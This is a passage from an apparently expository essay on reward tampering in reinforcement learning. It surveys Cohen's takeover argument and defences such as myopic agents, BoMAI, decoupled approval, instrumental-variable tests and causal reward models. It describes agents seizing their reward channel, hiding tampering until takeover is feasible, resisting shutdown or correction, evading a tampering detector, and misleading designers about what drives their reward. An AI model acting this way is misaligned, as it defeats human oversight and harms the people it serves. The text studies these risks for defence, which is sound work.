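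The threshold changes more if the designers might notice the test and switch the learner off. The learner would then lose all its later rewards, so both the expected loss and the expected gain grow in proportion to N, and a longer horizon no longer helps. At odds of 1,000 to 1, a test is not worth running if its chance of ending in shutdown is more than about one in a thousand. Cohen thinks that a brilliant agent can usually devise an experiment that sacrifices little reward. By this calculation, the experiment must also be very hard to notice, unless the learner already takes the proximal hypothesis seriously.

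The answer is also useless if the learner cannot act on it. Suppose an attempt to control the camera succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in shutdown. The attempt then yields an average reward of s per step, even if the proximal hypothesis is true. When s is one half or less, improving the world yields at least as much, so no result would change what the learner does. Cohen's list puts control of the channel after testing, but in this calculation a learner has no reason to test unless it has more than an even chance of gaining control.

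### Holding the channel against opposition

Cohen makes a stronger case that the learner would try to gain lasting control than that it would succeed. An agent that adds up rewards over a very long future gains from even tiny improvements in security. In his example, the agent raises the probability of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If it receives one reward per second and a failure would forfeit them all, that improvement adds about 28 million expected rewards. More protection against asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference always takes more energy, so in The Conversation's version of the argument, the agent would compete with people for every joule available on Earth.

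One of the interviewers asks why the agent wouldn't alter its own code, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replies that the altered code would produce reward only until someone shut the machine down, so the agent would need to prevent that as well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an agent that would lose everything if its tampering were discovered would wait until it had a workable plan for taking over, and might meanwhile earn rewards in the ordinary way to avoid suspicion. If so, designers who see no tampering cannot infer that the learner holds the distal hypothesis.

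Whether such a plan could work is a matter of judgement. When an interviewer points out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, Cohen agrees that doing so is very hard. His case depends on the learner being much better than people at such contests. He also doubts that other AI systems could prevent a takeover, because the learner could offer to secure maximal reward for them too and they would have no reason to refuse. This assumes that those systems also maximise long-term reward, and systems of another kind might refuse.

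### Chess and the role of the prior

Cohen gives a chess program as an example of a learner for which the argument fails. The hypothesis "I get reward when I win at chess" is fairly simple. Its proximal rival is that the program is on a planet called Earth, where a computer is simulating a chess game and issues the reward when it evaluates the game as won. Cohen thinks the second hypothesis is so much more complex that a rational program would take the first for granted. The program would also struggle to test the second, because it can only move pieces.

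In a common formal version of the preference for simple hypotheses, each extra bit of description halves the prior probability. Ten extra bits then give odds of about 1,000 to 1 against the more complex hypothesis, and thirty give about a billion to 1. Adding a planet and a computer to the rules of chess would presumably take far more than thirty bits. Since N must be greater than 1/p for a test to be worthwhile, the program would never run long enough to justify one.

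A learner that works in the wider world cannot rely on this protection. If its job requires a detailed model of computers and cameras, the description of those devices is already in its model. W and M are then two variables in the same model, and picking out one takes about as many bits as picking out the other. Cohen therefore says that his assumption about priors could hold for one agent and fail for another, or depend on how people deliver the reward. The assumption becomes more plausible as a learner acquires the general knowledge it needs to be useful.

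### Rewards marked "does not count"

During the interview, one of the hosts suggests holding up the card a few times in training and telling the learner that these rewards are not the real thing. The learner needs some way to receive this message, so Cohen imagines a button that the designers press to signal the computer whenever a reward does not count. The learner can then revise the proximal hypothesis to "reward is what the camera sees, as long as nobody is pressing the button". In every case that still counts, the box and the camera agree, so the data fit this hypothesis as well as they fit R = W.

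The revised hypothesis would also lead to the wrong behaviour. A learner that adopted it would do best by holding up a card and keeping people away from the button.

Cohen suggests that the marks might help by making the proximal hypothesis more complex, since it now needs an exception while the distal hypothesis stays the same. With enough such changes, designers might make the proximal hypothesis so complex that the learner never considers it. He says he would like people to find out whether such approaches are reasonable.

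By the arithmetic above, an exception that takes twenty bits to describe would multiply the odds for the distal hypothesis by about a million. But one exception covers every press of the button, so ten thousand marked rewards add no more complexity than the first few. To raise the odds further, the designers would need to mark rewards in many different ways that no short rule could summarise. The added complexity would protect them only until the learner made an unmarked test. If the odds were even before the designers added the marks, three separating trials would bring the odds back to about even.

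The proximal hypothesis correctly answers the cause question, so a prior of this kind has to make the learner keep a false belief about its own machinery. That may be possible if the learner never tests the belief, but every relevant observation would count against it.

### Learners with short horizons

Designers could limit how far ahead the learner looks without changing its beliefs. If only five rewards matter to it, the test in the earlier calculation is worthwhile only when the proximal hypothesis has a probability above one fifth. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently myopic learner should not behave as his argument predicts, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time it cares about. He finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to maximise its rewards over the next hour. But he warns that such an agent might try to break the clock that ends the hour, in which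 case what matters is how long breaking it would take.

The most extreme version considers only the next reward. *MONA* (2025) proposes this kind of training, with the reward for each action based on approval of its longer-term merits rather than feedback from its real-world results. The method targets reward hacking that takes several steps, not tampering that raises the next reward immediately. If a card reading 1.00 were within reach and holding it up had no downside, even a learner that cared only about its next reward would expect to gain by using the card, as long as it gave the proximal hypothesis any probability above zero.

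The 2021 paper by Cohen and colleagues combines a short horizon with physical isolation. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types its observations and rewards. It tries to maximize only the rewards in the current episode. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards are zero. BoMAI's words can therefore affect the outside world only after it has received all the rewards it is trying to maximize. Although it plans only for the current episode, it can learn from all past ones. BoMAI might discover that its reward depends on what the operator types and manipulate the operator. Cohen regards that as bad but not disastrous.

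BoMAI explores by handing control to a human mentor for some episodes, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that its predictions eventually become accurate for the mentor's actions and its own, but not for actions that neither takes. Two models of the world could therefore make the same predictions about everything that happens in the room and still differ on whether interfering with the outside world would raise the current episode's reward.

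Cohen and colleagues choose between such models using a prior that penalises a model for the memory it needs. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier paper on BoMAI, calls a model benign if it does not make the reward depend on outside events that the current episode's actions influence. The paper assumes that any accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true model. It proves that BoMAI will probably end up planning with a benign model if this assumption holds and the penalty is severe enough. The evidence for the assumption is indirect. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, memory use rose with the size of the environment.

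The memory penalty can succeed more easily than the marks on the card. If the room is secure, outside interference cannot affect the current episode's reward, so the prior favours a true belief, which further tests would support.

### From the cause of the reward to what the designer meant

Even a conclusive card experiment shows only what the reward depends on. *REALab* (2020) distinguishes two purposes of reward in reinforcement learning. Reward as evaluation specifies how well the agent has done the task, and the agent cannot modify it. Reward as feedback comes from a process in the agent's own world, which the agent can influence. The card shows the learner what its feedback depends on by creating a situation in which feedback and evaluation differ.

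The learner needs a further premise to get from "my reward depends on the camera" to "the designers want high camera readings". One such premise is that the designers meant the reward to indicate whatever it in fact depends on. This is a link assumption, and it is false in Cohen's laboratory. The agent that Cohen and colleagues describe makes this inference when it concludes that the sending of the reward was what satisfied its designers. Reward data cannot refute either this conclusion or the conclusion that the state of the world satisfied them, so the asymmetry between the hypotheses disappears when the question is what the designers intended. A learner that received a reward of 1.00 with the box at 0.40 could decide that it had fooled the equipment and that the designers were no happier than before.

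In the interview, Cohen defines reward as an observation that the agent's algorithm treats as evidence about its goal. Under that definition, the algorithm can supply the further premise. If it gives a reward received behind a card the same weight as any other, the card will lead the learner to adopt M as its goal. If it discounts rewards from a channel that the learner has interfered with, the learner can keep W.

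As with Dewey's value learners, the designers have to specify which treatment is correct. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) explain why this is so for agents that try to learn the intended reward function directly. Such an agent needs a likelihood, which gives the probability of each piece of user-provided data under each goal the user might have. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn the likelihood within its model. One proposed likelihood assumes that the user acts approximately rationally, but Everitt and colleagues note that it does not describe data the agent has tampered with.

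### Making tampering unprofitable

Some designs leave both questions open and try to ensure that the agent gains nothing by tampering. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues analyses one that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, which they call current-reward-function optimisation. It applies when a program calculates the reward from information about the state of the world and the agent might be able to change that program. Let S_t be the state at time t and θ_t the settings of the reward program at that time. At time k, the two kinds of agent maximise the following sums over future times t:

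- Standard agent: the sum of R(S_t; θ_t)
- Current-reward-function agent: the sum of R(S_t; θ_k)

The standard agent scores a future state with whatever program will be running then, so it can raise its score by installing one that gives higher scores. The other agent scores every future state with its current program, so it can't raise its score this way.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program at first mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can change the program's settings by stepping on certain squares, and the user corrects the settings if the agent passes by. The best policy depends on whether the agent takes into account that a different reward program would change its later choices.

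| Agent | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Standard | Change the settings so that both count, then collect rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, anticipating its changed choices | Avoid the user and collect rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring its changed choices | Leave the settings alone, let the user correct them and collect diamonds |

Only the last agent does what the designers want. An agent that anticipates its later choices has a reason to protect its present reward function, including any mistakes in it. An agent that ignores its later choices has no reason to resist or seek a correction, but this indifference makes it easier for someone else to alter its reward function by accident.

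The proof assumes that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world without regard to its own future settings. The first assumption would fail if other people could read the program, since an agent might then change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. For agents that anticipate their later choices, the proof also assumes that the program's settings carry no information about how the world will develop.

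In the box-and-camera example, which Everitt and colleagues do not discuss, the method prevents one kind of tampering and permits another. The agent would gain nothing by rewriting the program that reads the digits so that it always returns 1, because the current program would still read 0.40 from the resulting image. But if the agent holds a card up to the camera, the current program reads 1.00. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, tampering with the reward function's input, and illustrate it with an agent that in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens.

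The main remedy from Everitt and colleagues, which they take from Bill Hibbard (2012), is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has put up a card itself still believes the box reads 0.40, so its reward is 0.40. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. Someone also has to work out which part of the agent's internal state represents the box. The designers have then chosen W themselves, so the agent no longer has to infer its goal from a number that arrives from outside. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their methods leave open how to specify a good reward function.

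When no such function exists, the agent can learn one from experience and protect what it has learned. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested such a method in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Whenever the agent receives a reward that its learned model did not predict, it simulates two short runs of further training, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores the two resulting policies with its current estimate of long-term reward. The agent discards the experience if including it would lower the score.

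The experiments covered four grid worlds and three simulated robots, each with a way to earn reward that its designers did not intend. In one task, the agent was supposed to push a box upwards, but a square at the bottom gave a bonus of 5. A simulated arm could earn a bonus of 50 by staying in one small region for fifteen frames. Standard learning algorithms exploited these flaws. With the method added, the same algorithms performed about as well on the intended task as versions trained on the true reward. In a variant of the box task where the bonus was compatible with pushing the box upwards, the agent accepted every experience.

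The method starts from a set of experiences without any hacking, which Opryshko and colleagues say it needs for identifiability. As they note, these data do not show the intended reward where it differs from the observed one. Clear-view data have the same limitation. The agent's first estimate of a hack's value is therefore an extrapolation, and the method works when that extrapolation happens to favour the intended task. If the estimate is always within ε of the true long-term reward, accepting an experience can reduce true performance by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out, but nothing guarantees that ε is small.

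In one grid world, which closely resembles the card, the agent waters tomatoes, and a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. For this test, Opryshko and colleagues gave the agent a model of the environment without the delusion, which it used to score its policies. In effect, they let it see W. The safeguard also does not distinguish hacks from corrections. If a designer repaired a mistaken reward and the agent's current estimate scored the resulting behaviour poorly, the agent would discard that experience too.

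## Using random variation as an instrument

So far, whenever the learner could also see the box, holding a card in front of the camera has shown what the reward depends on. This assumed that nothing else affecting the reward changed along with the card. Suppose an engineer decides when to hold up cards. Each card shows a number 0.2 higher than the one on the box, and on those days the engineer also adds a bonus of 0.2 to make up for the confusion. If the reward is the number on the box plus any bonus, the learner receives R = M every day. It would receive the same rewards if R followed the camera and there were no bonuses.

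We can distinguish between these explanations by tossing a coin. Suppose a card goes up when the coin lands heads, and the engineer gives bonuses without regard to the toss. The average reward will be 0.2 higher after heads than after tails if the reward follows the camera, but the same after both if it follows the box.

The toss is an instrument, a source of variation that is as good as random, moves one variable and affects the outcome only through it. Econometricians began developing instruments in the 1920s for data in which people choose their own treatment. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, contrasts these data with the fertiliser trials that early statisticians studied, where experimenters decided which plots got which fertiliser. In one of his examples, everyone hunts or fishes, whichever they do better, so comparing hunters' takings with fishermen's would not show what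 an average person would gain by switching. A learner that holds up cards only where it expects a reward has the same problem with its own records, which it can avoid by letting a coin toss decide when to hold up a card.

### Three conditions and a ratio

Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, give a formal definition of an instrument, which *Bridging Methodologies* (2024) separates into three conditions. For the coin and the card, they are:

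- Relevance: the toss changes what the camera reads.
- Independence: the toss is unrelated to everything else that influences the reward, such as the engineer's bonuses.
- Exclusion: the toss affects the reward only through what the camera reads.

The learner can test relevance by comparing M after heads and after tails. Imbens and Angrist describe the rest of their definition as untestable and point out that assigning the instrument at random does not guarantee it. Their example is the US draft lottery for the Vietnam War, which gave each date of birth a random number. Economists have used these numbers to estimate how military service affected later earnings. *Labour by Design* (2022) notes that, even with random numbers, exclusion would fail if some men left the country to avoid the draft and their absence affected their later earnings.

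When all three conditions hold, the effect is a ratio. Suppose for now that R = bM + u, where u stands for every other influence on the reward. Going from tails to heads changes the average reward by b times the change in average M, plus any change in average u. Independence and exclusion make the change in u zero, so

b = (change in average R) / (change in average M).

For an instrument Z with more than two values, the corresponding formula is Cov(Z, R)/Cov(Z, M), where the covariance Cov measures how two variables vary together.

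Imbens's data on a New York fish market show how much difference an instrument can make. They cover 111 days of one dealer's whiting sales. A line fitted to the logarithms of price and quantity suggests that a 1% higher price goes with 0.54% less fish sold. As in Koopmans's example, this line need not be the demand curve. Storms can serve as an instrument, as rainfall did in that example, because they keep boats in harbour.

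| | Days | Average log price | Average log quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stormy | 32 | 0.04 | 8.27 |
| Not stormy | 79 | −0.29 | 8.63 |

The ratio is (8.27 − 8.63)/(0.04 + 0.29), or about −1.1. A 1% higher price therefore reduces the amount buyers want by about 1.1%, twice the estimate from the fitted line. The calculation assumes storms do not change how much fish people want to buy. If bad weather also kept diners away from restaurants, part of the fall in quantity would come from lower demand, and the ratio would overstate the effect of price.

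### Two causes need two kinds of variation

In the equation R = aW + bM + u, the reward has two possible causes. The reasoning of the econometricians cited here applies to rewards, although they did not write about them. Suppose a coin flip determines whether the world receives a shipment of medicine, which raises the number on the box by 0.4. The view is clear, so the camera's reading also rises by 0.4. A second coin flip determines whether the camera films a card showing a number 0.2 higher than the one on the box.

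| Random variation | Change in W | Change in M | Change in R if R = W | Change in R if R = M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Card | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The medicine raises the reward by 0.4 under both hypotheses, so the learner can't use it to tell which is true. If the learner treated W as the only cause, the ratio would be 0.4/0.4 = 1, which would seem to show that the reward follows the world. Treating M as the only cause would give the same ratio and seem to show that the reward follows M. Both calculations assume exclusion, which may be false in either case because the medicine changes both variables. The card, however, raises the reward by 0 under the distal hypothesis and by 0.2 under the proximal one.

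More generally, suppose one instrument changes W by w₁, M by m₁ and R by r₁, and another changes them by w₂, m₂ and r₂. Exclusion now means that each instrument affects the reward only through W and M. Then

- r₁ = aw₁ + bm₁
- r₂ = aw₂ + bm₂.

Multiplying the first equation by m₂, the second by m₁ and subtracting eliminates b. A similar step eliminates a. The results are

- a(w₁m₂ − w₂m₁) = r₁m₂ − r₂m₁
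- b(w₁m₂ − w₂m₁) = w₁r₂ − w₂r₁.

The learner can solve for a and b if and only if w₁m₂ − w₂m₁ is not zero, so the instruments must move W and M in different proportions. Econometricians call this the rank condition. With any number of instruments, at least two must differ in this way. For the medicine and the card, the expression is 0.4 × 0.2 − 0 × 0.4 = 0.08. If the card raises the reward by 0.2, the equations give a = 0 and b = 1. If the card does not change the reward, they give a = 1 and b = 0.

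With a clear view or the halving camera, every random way of improving the world would move W and M in the same proportion, so even a hundred of them would not satisfy the condition. The two instruments can both affect W, though. An instrument that raised W by 0.1 and M by 0.3 would work as well as the card when paired with the medicine, since 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.4 is also 0.08. A third instrument would let the learner check whether all three give the same a and b.

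Choosing the cards by coin toss also helps a learner that cannot see the box. The distal hypothesis could otherwise survive if the box happened to match every card, but with the toss, the box would have to follow the coin. The learner can rule that out if it knows that the toss does not affect the world, but it would need to see W to check that the toss has no effect.

An estimate can be imprecise even when the rank condition holds. Suppose the reward varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the card changes M by 0.2 and does not change W, estimating b with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 200 days with heads and 200 with tails. If the card changes M by only 0.02, the same precision takes about 20,000 days of each.

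### An effect only where the instrument reaches

These calculations assume that a and b are the same everywhere. Imbens and Angrist showed what the ratio means when effects differ from person to person. In their setting, each person either receives a treatment, such as military service, or does not. Switching the instrument on moves a share p₊ of people into the treatment, whose average effect on them is e₊. It may also move a share p₋ out of the treatment, whose average effect on them is e₋. The average outcome then changes by p₊e₊ − p₋e₋, and the proportion treated changes by p₊ − p₋.

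The ratio of these changes can have the wrong sign. Suppose there are many rooms, each with its own box and camera, and assistants receive a random signal to change the cards. In 60% of rooms they put up a card, which raises the reward by 0.2. In the other 40% they misread the signal and take down a card that was raising the reward by 0.6. The average reward changes by 0.12 − 0.24 = −0.12 and the proportion of rooms with cards rises by 0.2, so the ratio is −0.6, even though cards raise the reward in every room.

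Imbens and Angrist rule this out by assuming monotonicity, meaning that the instrument never moves two people in opposite directions. This seems plausible for the draft, since a man who would serve with a late lottery number would presumably also serve with an earlier one. It is less plausible when two officials screen applicants for a social programme, because the stricter official may accept someone the more lenient one would reject. If p₋ is zero, the ratio equals e₊, which they call the local average treatment effect because it is the average effect on people whose treatment the instrument changes.

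Now suppose the boxes all read 0.40 and a mechanical arm holds up cards reading 1.00 at random. The arm can reach the camera in 60% of rooms, and the other rooms are locked. If rewards follow the camera wherever the arm can reach, the average reward across all rooms rises by 0.36 and the proportion of rooms with cards rises by 0.6. Dividing the first increase by the second gives 0.60, the effect of a card in the open rooms. This calculation would be the same whether rewards in the locked rooms followed the camera, the box or something else. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) similarly explains that estimating the effect on people whose treatment the instrument never changes requires further assumptions.

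A learner that gets a key after training therefore has no experimental evidence about the locked rooms. An intermediate estimate is also ambiguous. If cards raise the average reward by half as much as they raise M, every reward might depend equally on the box and the camera, or rewards might follow the box in half the open rooms and the camera in the other half.

*Instrumental Variables Before and LATEr* (2014), a comment on Imbens's review, describes an active but unsettled debate among economists about how useful a local effect is for deciding what to do. The local effect is a good guide for a learner deciding whether to use a card in an open room, but it is a poor guide for designers deciding whether to let the learner into the other rooms.

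### When the learner reacts to the instrument

A learner that can influence its reward channel can react to the instrument, much as a person might leave the country to avoid the draft. Suppose the reward follows the box, but the learner complains whenever it sees a card, and the engineer gives it a bonus of 0.2 to stop the complaints. The card then raises both M and the reward by 0.2, so the calculation gives b = 1 even though the camera has no effect on the reward.

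The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the reward follows the camera, and the learner acts to hide this from its designers. Each time a card goes up, the learner lowers the number on the wire by 0.2, so the reward doesn't change and the designers conclude that b = 0. The coin is fair in both cases, and more tosses would only make the designers more confident in the wrong answer.

A reaction does no harm if it affects the reward only through variables that the designers measure. Suppose the learner stops working when it sees a card, so the card changes W by −0.1 as well as M by 0.2. The designers can put both numbers into the equations and still find a and b. They could also reduce the problem by recording the reward before the learner has time to react, although a learner that could predict the tosses might act in advance.

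### Asking what the designer meant

Even a perfect pair of instruments can settle only the cause question. Randomising more of the learner's actions would not help with the intention question, because the reversed twins produce the same observed rewards under every policy, including randomised ones.

To learn what the designer meant, the learner needs a different outcome. Let J be the designer's judgement of how things are going, and suppose J = cW + dM. The designer who wants a better world has c = 1 and d = 0, and the camera tester has c = 0 and d = 1. Only the designer can observe J, but the learner might have a reading of it, Q = J + e, where e is the difference between the reading and the judgement. For example, Q could be the designer's answer in an interview. The medicine and the card then identify c and d just as they identified a and b, provided that neither changes e.

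Here exclusion means that random variation affects the reading only by changing the designer's judgement, so exclusion is a link assumption. Suppose both designers give their interviews while watching the camera's picture, and the first assumes the number on the screen is the number on the box. A card raises both their answers by 0.2. The learner would conclude that both want high camera readings, when only one does. Using the reward itself as Q leads to the same mistake.

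Stated preferences can change without any attempt to change what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a system's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the system trains on the model's predictions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Booth (2025) tried to get people to express their preferences in the way a given algorithm assumes they do. They tested several kinds of intervention, including changes to people's training and to the interface, and each had a significant effect for at least one of the assumed models. They aimed to improve the data, but their results also show how exclusion can fail. If a random change to the interface shifts people's answers, the shift may reflect how they express their preferences rather than what they prefer.

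### Judging one action while taking another

Even a learner that cares only about its next reward gains from using a card within reach. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes using randomisation to remove this gain. The feedback is a user's approval of an action, which is supposed to already account for the action's long-term consequences. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the user about the other (the query). It then uses the answer to adjust how likely it is to choose the queried action.

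Suppose an agent can either work or tamper with its feedback. The user's true approval is 0.8 for working and 0.1 for tampering, but tampering adds 5 to the feedback at that step.

| Action taken | Feedback if the query is "work" | Feedback if the query is "tamper" |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Tamper | 5.8 | 5.1 |

A standard agent receives feedback only on the action it takes, so it compares 0.8 for working with 5.1 for tampering and learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent can receive any of the four values. Asking about working brings 0.7 more feedback than asking about tampering, whichever action the agent takes, so it learns to work. Tampering still raises its feedback, but by the same amount for both queries.

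Uesato and colleagues prove this for corruption that adds an amount c, which may depend on the state the agent reaches but not on the query. Let δ(k) be the true approval of query k, and let g(k) be the change in the agent's settings that makes k more likely (formally, the gradient of the log of its probability). The average update is proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c) g(k)] = E[δ(k) g(k)] + E[c] E[g(k)].

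The last term splits into a product because the agent draws the query independently of the action that causes the corruption. One factor, E[g(k)], is zero because an agent cannot make all its actions more likely at once. That leaves only the term with the true approval, so on average the agent learns as if there were no corruption.

The query meets all three conditions for an instrument, although Uesato and colleagues do not call it one. It affects the user's approval, the agent draws it independently of its action, and by assumption it does not affect the corruption. This assumption also rules out the reversed twin. Reversing approval would mean lowering the feedback for a popular query and raising it for an unpopular one, but corruption that does not depend on the query adds the same amount to both.

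They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. The task was to collect apples, including a large one behind a locked door.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
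| Trained on feedback it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval and looking only one step ahead. An agent trained this way but without decoupling did not seek out the blocks, though it tampered when it came across them. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain by tampering. With another learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

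The experiments also tested an approach that, unlike decoupled approval, depends on recognising tampering. A neural network trained to detect tampering penalised the standard agent and could end its episodes early. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

This approach depends on the corruption being unrelated to the query. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if taking it raises the feedback specifically for queries about that action, and they think this could happen in many real settings. Suppose tampering adds 5 only when the query is "tamper", and the agent tampers with probability p. The average feedback for "tamper" is then 0.1 + 5p, which exceeds the 0.8 for "work" when p is above 0.14. The agent learns to tamper less if it starts below this probability and more if it starts above it. Uesato and colleagues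 suspect that their guarantee could still hold when such actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work.

The method also assumes that the user's approval is accurate. This held in the experiments because the approval came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards. A human user's judgement could be mistaken even if decoupling protects it on its way to the agent. The randomisation is also local, since the agent asks only about states it visits and actions it has some chance of choosing.

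### Random templates for human ratings

In RLHF, reward models often learn that people prefer long, confident answers with bullet points, and language models then produce such answers regardless of quality. Fokoué (2026) suggests in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* using an instrument to measure how much people value an answer's quality apart from its presentation. His example is a randomly assigned response template, which would constrain the format independently of the content. Dividing the covariance of template and preference by the covariance of template and quality would then give the effect of quality on preference.

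The template is a poor instrument for this purpose. Suppose a rating is β times the quality of an answer plus γ times a measure of its format, plus other influences unrelated to the template. If the template changes the quality by q and the format by f, the ratio is

(βq + γf)/q = β + γf/q.

This equals β only if γf is zero. A template changes the format, so γf is zero only if raters don't respond to format at all, but their response to format is why an instrument was needed. With β = 1, γ = 0.5, f = 1 and q = 0.2, the estimate is 3.5 instead of 1. If the content is kept fixed, q is zero and the ratio is undefined.

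Fokoué did not test the idea. His simulation of reward hacking instead statistically removes the part of the data that answer length can predict. The simulation also sets the effect of length on preferences to zero, so it cannot show what happens when raters respond to presentation.

Templates could still help measure γ, the effect of format. If they change the format and leave the content alone, they do for ratings what the card did for rewards. Measuring β would also require random variation in quality, such as replacing a correct answer with a wrong one while keeping everything else the same. The two together would satisfy the rank condition. Even then, the ratings alone would not show whether raters who like bullet points are responding to superficial polish or find the answers easier to read, which the designers may well want.

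In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of change to test reward models rather than human raters. They replaced correct final answers in solutions to math problems with wrong ones and kept the rest of the text. Their own reward model, CausalRM, gave the altered solution a lower score in 86% of cases, and a standard reward model did so in 65%.

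For the other test, they added the opening phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of training dialogues. A rule that looked only for the phrase, and guessed when both answers or neither had it, would have picked the preferred answer in about 80% of these pairs. In the test data, they added the phrase at random to 30% of both kinds of answer, so it no longer carried information about quality. On test dialogues of the same kind as the training data, the standard model's accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower than that of models trained on unaltered data, while CausalRM's was less than 2 points lower.

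### Environments that change only the irrelevant features

Yang and colleagues also give a theorem about when a learner can separate the features that determine a reward from the spurious ones that do not. They suppose that data come from several environments, which differ only in their spurious features. In the running example, these could be laboratories whose boxes show the same mix of numbers but whose cameras see different cards. The theorem concerns a learned representation, meaning a summary that the learner computes from its observations. It requires three things:

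- If an event depends on the spurious features, its probability differs between at least two environments.
- The representation has the same distribution in every environment.
- The representation contains everything needed to predict the reward, and the true relevant features contain nothing superfluous.

The representation has the same distribution in every laboratory. If it depended on the cards, some event defined by its values would have different probabilities in different laboratories, so it can depend only on the boxes. It also cannot merge two values of the relevant features, because those features contain only information needed to predict the reward, and merging values would lose some of it. The representation therefore carries the same information as the relevant features, possibly in another form.

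The first requirement is very strong. Suppose the cards in one laboratory read between 0 and 0.2 above the box, and those in another read between 0.2 and 0.4 above it, with all values in each range equally likely. A card lies in the upper half of its laboratory's range when M − W is between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.3 and 0.4. This event depends entirely on the cards, yet its probability is one half in both laboratories, so a representation could include it and still have the same distribution in both. A theorem of Lyapunov's implies that such an event exists for any finite number of environments when spurious features vary continuously. A practical version of the result would therefore need further limits on the representations the learner can use.

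The theorem also assumes that the reward does not depend on the spurious features, so it assumes the answer to the cause question. The learner can check one consequence of this assumption. If the laboratories differ only in their cards and the reward follows the boxes, the average reward must be the same in all of them. If it varies with the cards, the reward depends on M, and M is a relevant feature by the theorem's definition. Similarly, if human raters do give higher marks to longer answers, length is one of the causes of their ratings, and calling it spurious is a claim about what the designers intended.

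CausalRM learns from a single set of preferences, and its training does not compare environments. It splits its internal summary of an answer into two parts, predicts the reward from one, and trains the other to be useless for predicting it. Its results are therefore evidence for this design rather than for the theorem.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) have the designers specify what is spurious by choosing a measurable stand-in for it, such as answer length. The method then keeps only the features that are statistically independent of the stand-in. This makes the link assumption explicit, but it can discard too much. If careful answers tend to be longer, the method treats carefulness as spurious. Ng and colleagues use almost the same variation requirement as Yang and colleagues. They describe two values of the stand-in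 as enough, but two values cannot satisfy the requirement when the spurious features vary continuously.

Ng and colleagues' second method is for cases where nobody can name the spurious features in advance. It uses several raters, each of whom responds to only some features of an answer. If one rater responds to features 1 to 4 and another to features 3 to 5, the method recovers the information in features 3 and 4. These are the intended features only if every rater responds to all the intended ones and no spurious feature influences every rater. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious feature shared by all the raters would be "indistinguishable from a true causal one". If all the raters watched the box through the same camera, a card would change all their ratings, and the method would keep the camera's reading as something the raters value.

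## Checking one reward channel against others

If some raters watched the box directly and others watched it through the camera, a card would make their ratings disagree, and comparing them would reveal a problem. An ordinary reinforcement learner can't make such a comparison. The robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower learns the shower's reward only while standing there, when the sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues call such a state self-observing. If the sensor overstates the shower's reward, readings from the rest of the house can't reveal the error.

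### Reports from other states

The proposed remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent observe a state's reward from other states. In state s, the agent receives the name of a randomly chosen state s′ and R_s(s′), the reward of s′ as observed from s. R_s(s′) is blank if s provides no information about s′. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every entry is blank except R_s(s). A state s is corrupt if any reward observed from it differs from the true reward.

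The robot could, for example, ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues also suggest careful human evaluations in the laboratory. Another source they suggest is stories, which can describe almost any state and which the agent can hear in many places. An agent might find a state where it hears only stories about its own greatness, but stories it hears elsewhere could still contradict them.

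Checking reward channels against each other works only if corruption depends on where the agent is and not on which state is being evaluated. That is plausible for a wet sensor, which garbles all the reward information the robot receives in the shower but works normally in the kitchen. It is less plausible for a supervisor with mistaken views about showers, who would give the same wrong answer whichever room the robot was in. Everitt and colleagues say that errors of judgement probably need different assumptions.

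Their two-state example amounts to adding cross-reports to the earlier case of the shower and the cake, in which the robot knows that at most one state is corrupt. Every reward is now 0 or 1.

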